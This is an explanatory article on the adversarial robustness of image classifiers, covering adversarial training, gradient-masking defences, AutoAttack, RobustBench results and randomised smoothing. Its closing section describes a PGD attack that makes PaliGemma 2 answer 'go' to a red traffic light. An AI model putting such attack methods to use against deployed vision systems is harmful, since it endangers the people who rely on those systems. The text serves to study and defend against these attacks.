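The four-pixel classifier shows one such step. FGSM turned its picture of a dog into (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8), which scores −0.1 and is labelled "ostrich". The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.475 for this picture, so the loss changes with each weight at a rate of (0.475 − 1) times the pixel value. If the program moves each weight by half that rate in the direction that lowers the loss, the weights become about (1.13, −1.87, 1.11, −0.79) and the constant b rises to 1.06. The original picture now scores 0.99. The worst perturbation of size 0.1 lowers that by 0.1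 × (1.13 + 1.87 + 1.11 + 0.79) = 0.49, to 0.50, so the label stays "dog". Training on pictures of ostriches would move the weights the other way, so real training takes many rounds.

The main drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, say that with the usual ten attack steps, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A single-step attack takes much less, but the network may suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks during training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that avoided this failure only half the time. With an added safeguard, the method avoided it in all four runs and reached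 a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-18.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. This fits the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary networks use faint patterns that predict the label but can be changed by an attacker. A network that learns to ignore those patterns loses useful information. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the drop in accuracy by comparing published robust networks with ordinary ones. When the architectures matched exactly, the robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average gap was 14 points.

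A popular variant called TRADES lets the designer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Its training loss is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture plus β times a measure of how much the attack changes the network's output. A larger β does not always make the network more resistant. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports that raising β from 2 to 6 on one transformer lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

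### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can defeat PGD without moving any of the boundaries between labels. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a defence masks its gradients if the gradient no longer points usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, but an attacker who follows the gradient, as PGD does, can't find them.

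Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, a classic defence, in 2015. The designer trains a first network whose softmax divides every logit by a number called the temperature, for example 100, and then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first network's scores. When the second network goes into use, the designer removes the division, so the softmax receives far larger logits than it would in an ordinary network.

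Suppose the toy network's logits of 5, 3 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "ostrich" become 500, 300 and 0. The softmax score for "cat" is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small to store as an ordinary 32-bit number, so it rounds to zero. "Dog" gets a score of exactly 1, and the loss and its gradient are both zero. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow, so they don't change the picture.

But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change their order, so every picture keeps its label. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the logits instead of the softmax scores, and the gap between 500 and 0 still has a usable slope. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every attempt.

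Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found the same weakness in much of the field in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from a leading conference that year and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Their methods depended on how each defence hid the gradient:

- If a defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixel values, the attacker runs that step normally on the forward pass and uses a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The straight-through estimator in the printing experiment is a simple version.
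- If a defence changes the picture or network at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in Expectation Over Transformation.
- If the gradient vanishes or explodes in a long chain of calculations, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the chain.

An attack designed around a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack. It assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, as did the attacks that broke the detectors described earlier.

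### Signs of a masked gradient

One simple check that can expose masking before anyone designs an adaptive attack is to remove the limit on the noise. An attacker who can change every pixel to any value can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read ballot papers, one network was still 16% accurate under an iterative attack with no limit on the noise. The attack had failed, so its results with limited noise were unreliable too.

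Another check is to compare white-box attacks, which use the model's weights, with attacks that use only queries. A white-box attacker has more information, so query attacks shouldn't do better. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found that they did do better against two earlier defences, CAAA and SODEF, and concluded that both defences masked their gradients.

Plotting the loss around a picture also helps to test a defence. The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence had seemed effective in its original tests, but its plot was full of spikes that would trap gradient descent. The plot became much smoother when the evaluators switched off the defence's random changes to the picture. They concluded that these existing checks would have shown the original results to be untrustworthy.

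### What AutoAttack runs

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and no two are alike, so they are a poor basis for a league table. Most researchers report accuracy under AutoAttack instead, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss based on ratios of logits.
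- FAB, also aimed at particular labels, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, much as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack, the random search that needs no gradient.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

The ratio of logits is meant to counter defences like distillation. In its simplest form, it divides the correct label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the toy network this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. For the version with logits 100 times as large it is (500 − 300)/(500 − 0), which is also 0.4, so inflating the logits no longer removes the slope.

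RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare defences. Its entries from late 2020 include four published defences with clean accuracy of about 89% to 94% and robust accuracy of 1.35% or less. An ordinary network in the same list had clean accuracy of 94.78% and robust accuracy of 0.00%. But AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, so it can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find. RobustBench therefore restricts the kinds of model it accepts.

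### The best scores so far

When Bunzel analysed RobustBench in July 2026, the top models all used a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The table compares them with other networks. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong label.

| Test and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
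| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 (2025) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Amini and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 (2024) | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 (2024) | 75.13% | 44.78% |
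| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Amini and colleagues, Swin-L (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

These are large networks for the task. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters and an 82-layer version has 316 million, so the 94-layer network should have about 365 million. Swin-L, a transformer, has about 200 million. The newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so an unlisted network may have done better since.

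Under the L∞ budgets, attacks still make the leading network misclassify about a fifth of the pictures that it otherwise gets right, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 one. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, so a company that adopted one of these robust networks instead would get more errors on unaltered images.

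MeanSparse adds a step to a network that has already had adversarial training. The step replaces a feature's value with that feature's average if the two are closer than a threshold, which is based on how much the feature normally varies. With an average of 1 and a threshold of 0.1, for example, a value of 1.07 becomes 1, while 1.3 stays as it is. This removes small changes near the average, which carry little information about the label but which an attacker can combine in large numbers.

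Amini and colleagues add the step after training because its slope is zero near the average. This could also hide some of the gradient from an attacker. Square Attack provides a partial check because it needs no gradient. Any resulting error is limited, since the networks scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet before the step was added.

### Would larger networks and more data solve it?

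More training data, most of it artificial, has greatly improved resistance to attack. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 pictures and generated ones. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with real pictures alone and 73.8% when nine in ten were generated. Larger models and longer training also helped. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes through the data, and their larger one reached 74.97% after 10,000.

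Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out where this leads. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the results with a formula of this kind:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not, so it sets a floor. Both B and E depend on how realistic the generated pictures are. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with perfectly realistic pictures and unlimited computation.

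Bartoldson and colleagues then asked people to label altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people would also score about 90%, roughly 15 points above that network. People make the remaining errors because roughly one altered picture in ten no longer looks like its original label. In one example, people didn't agree that a picture labelled "horse" showed a horse. A budget of 8/255 can evidently change what people see in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, so a perfect score would require agreeing with labels that people reject.

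The human study was small, and the noise was calculated to fool a network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure people's accuracy against noise designed to fool them. The forecast is also a long extrapolation. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics chips of 2024. The best network in the study took just over 10²¹, about a billionth of that. Scaling alone is therefore not a practical way to close the gap, although better training methods might change the estimate.

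### Guarantees from random noise

AutoAttack can show that a network is vulnerable, but proving that it is safe requires other methods. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test pictures for which a program proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's correct label. This share can't exceed accuracy under AutoAttack, since no attack within the budget can succeed on a picture with a valid proof.

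Exact proofs are hard for large networks, but randomised smoothing works with a network of any size. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave its best-known guarantee in 2019. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each one, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the network gives this label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, no perturbation can change the result as long as its L2 norm is below

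R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

The guarantee works because a small perturbation barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so most of it covers the same pictures as before. In the worst case, a perturbation of size r reduces the winning label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28. A perturbation of size 0.2 can then reduce the share to 68% at worst. Another label could win once the share falls to 50%, which takes a perturbation of at least 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, so R is 0.32.

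An L2 norm of 0.32, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, allows each value to change by about 0.0008 (0.32/√150,528), or a fifth of a grey level. An attacker who changes every value by 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, produces a norm of 6.1, about 19 times what the guarantee covers. The guarantee still has some value, because Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for an ordinary Inception v3 had an average norm of 0.32 when any wrong label counted as success.

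The defender can increase σ, but the network then has to recognise noisier pictures and makes more mistakes. The defender also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed norm is about 0.62. Labelling one picture this way takes 1,000 runs of the network.

### Do recent defences hold up?

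Testing with PGD alone can be misleading, as the reinforcement-learning defence from 2026 shows. That network's accuracy under PGD was 56%, compared with 5% for an ordinary network, but Zou and colleagues also ran AutoAttack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Targeted APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.58% | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.73% | 11.96% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 21.77% | 19.55% |
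| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial training | 35.4% | 32.41% |

Reinforcement learning on its own made almost no difference to either attack. The PGD attack had an L2 budget of 7, which allows an average change of about 32 grey levels in every value of a CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker with that much freedom should fool nearly any network, so the 56% accuracy under PGD suggests that the attack was failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

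Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training is more promising. The combination resisted both attacks better than adversarial training alone, and misleading gradients can't explain the gain under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. However, Zou and colleagues used a weak form of adversarial training, with single-step attacks and a budget of 3/255, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning would improve the much stronger networks on RobustBench.

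Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, combine nine ResNet-18 networks. They train one on ordinary pictures, four on FGSM examples and four on PGD examples, and another component weights the networks' answers. They report clean accuracy above 90% and better resistance than earlier defences of this type. They argue that the defence doesn't mask its gradients, because their attacks work backwards through all nine networks, the defence uses no randomness when it classifies a picture, and accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger.

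These checks are sensible, but passing them doesn't rule out masking, because a stronger attack can still do somewhat more damage when the gradient is only partly masked. Meymani and Razavi-Far list FGSM and several forms of PGD, all of which follow the gradient. The network trained by reinforcement learning also withstood 250 steps of PGD, but that attack follows the gradient too. A result under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would be much better evidence.

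The fast training method with the added safeguard passed a harder test, the full AutoAttack set, with a robust accuracy of 50.45%. FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that APGD had missed, as a tester would expect from a network with usable gradients. The score is also far more modest than the early claims for many defences that later failed.

### Are vision-language models better off?

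Someone who has the weights of a model that can discuss pictures in sentences can attack it as a classifier whose labels are all the words or parts of words it can produce next. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in January 2026, demonstrates this on PaliGemma 2, an open model with about 3 billion parameters.

NVIDIA showed PaliGemma 2 a picture of a red traffic light and asked, "should I stop or go?" The model answered "stop". The attacker could change the picture but not the question. NVIDIA used PGD to raise the logit for "go" and lower the logit for "stop", computing gradients back through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels.

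| Step | Logit for "stop" | Logit for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

After four steps, the model still gave "stop" almost four times the probability of "go". After 20 steps, it gave "go" about 3,400 times the probability of "stop". The same method also produced "eject", an answer that designers of a driving system would not expect. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to check a model's output and to keep separate safety controls around it.

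This test used one picture and one question, and NVIDIA describes the necessary change as small without giving a figure. NVIDIA also tried a patch, a square like a printed sticker whose pixels the attacker could set freely. The patch worked only if its position was exact to the pixel, so it would probably fail as a real sticker. NVIDIA suggests adding Expectation Over Transformation, which attackers have used against ordinary classifiers since 2017.

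Independent work supports the same conclusion, including the tiny change that made Qwen3-VL describe a cat as someone cooking and the transfer attacks on commercial models. These results do not give a robust accuracy comparable with the RobustBench figures, because the tasks, budgets and definitions of success all differ.

The amount of computation adversarial training requires is one reason to doubt that it will soon protect large general-purpose models as well as it protects small classifiers. Training the network that scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 took about a fortieth of the computation used to train Llama 7B, a language model from 2023, even though the network only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes. Bartoldson and colleagues note that other researchers already question whether anyone can make large general-purpose models robust in this way.
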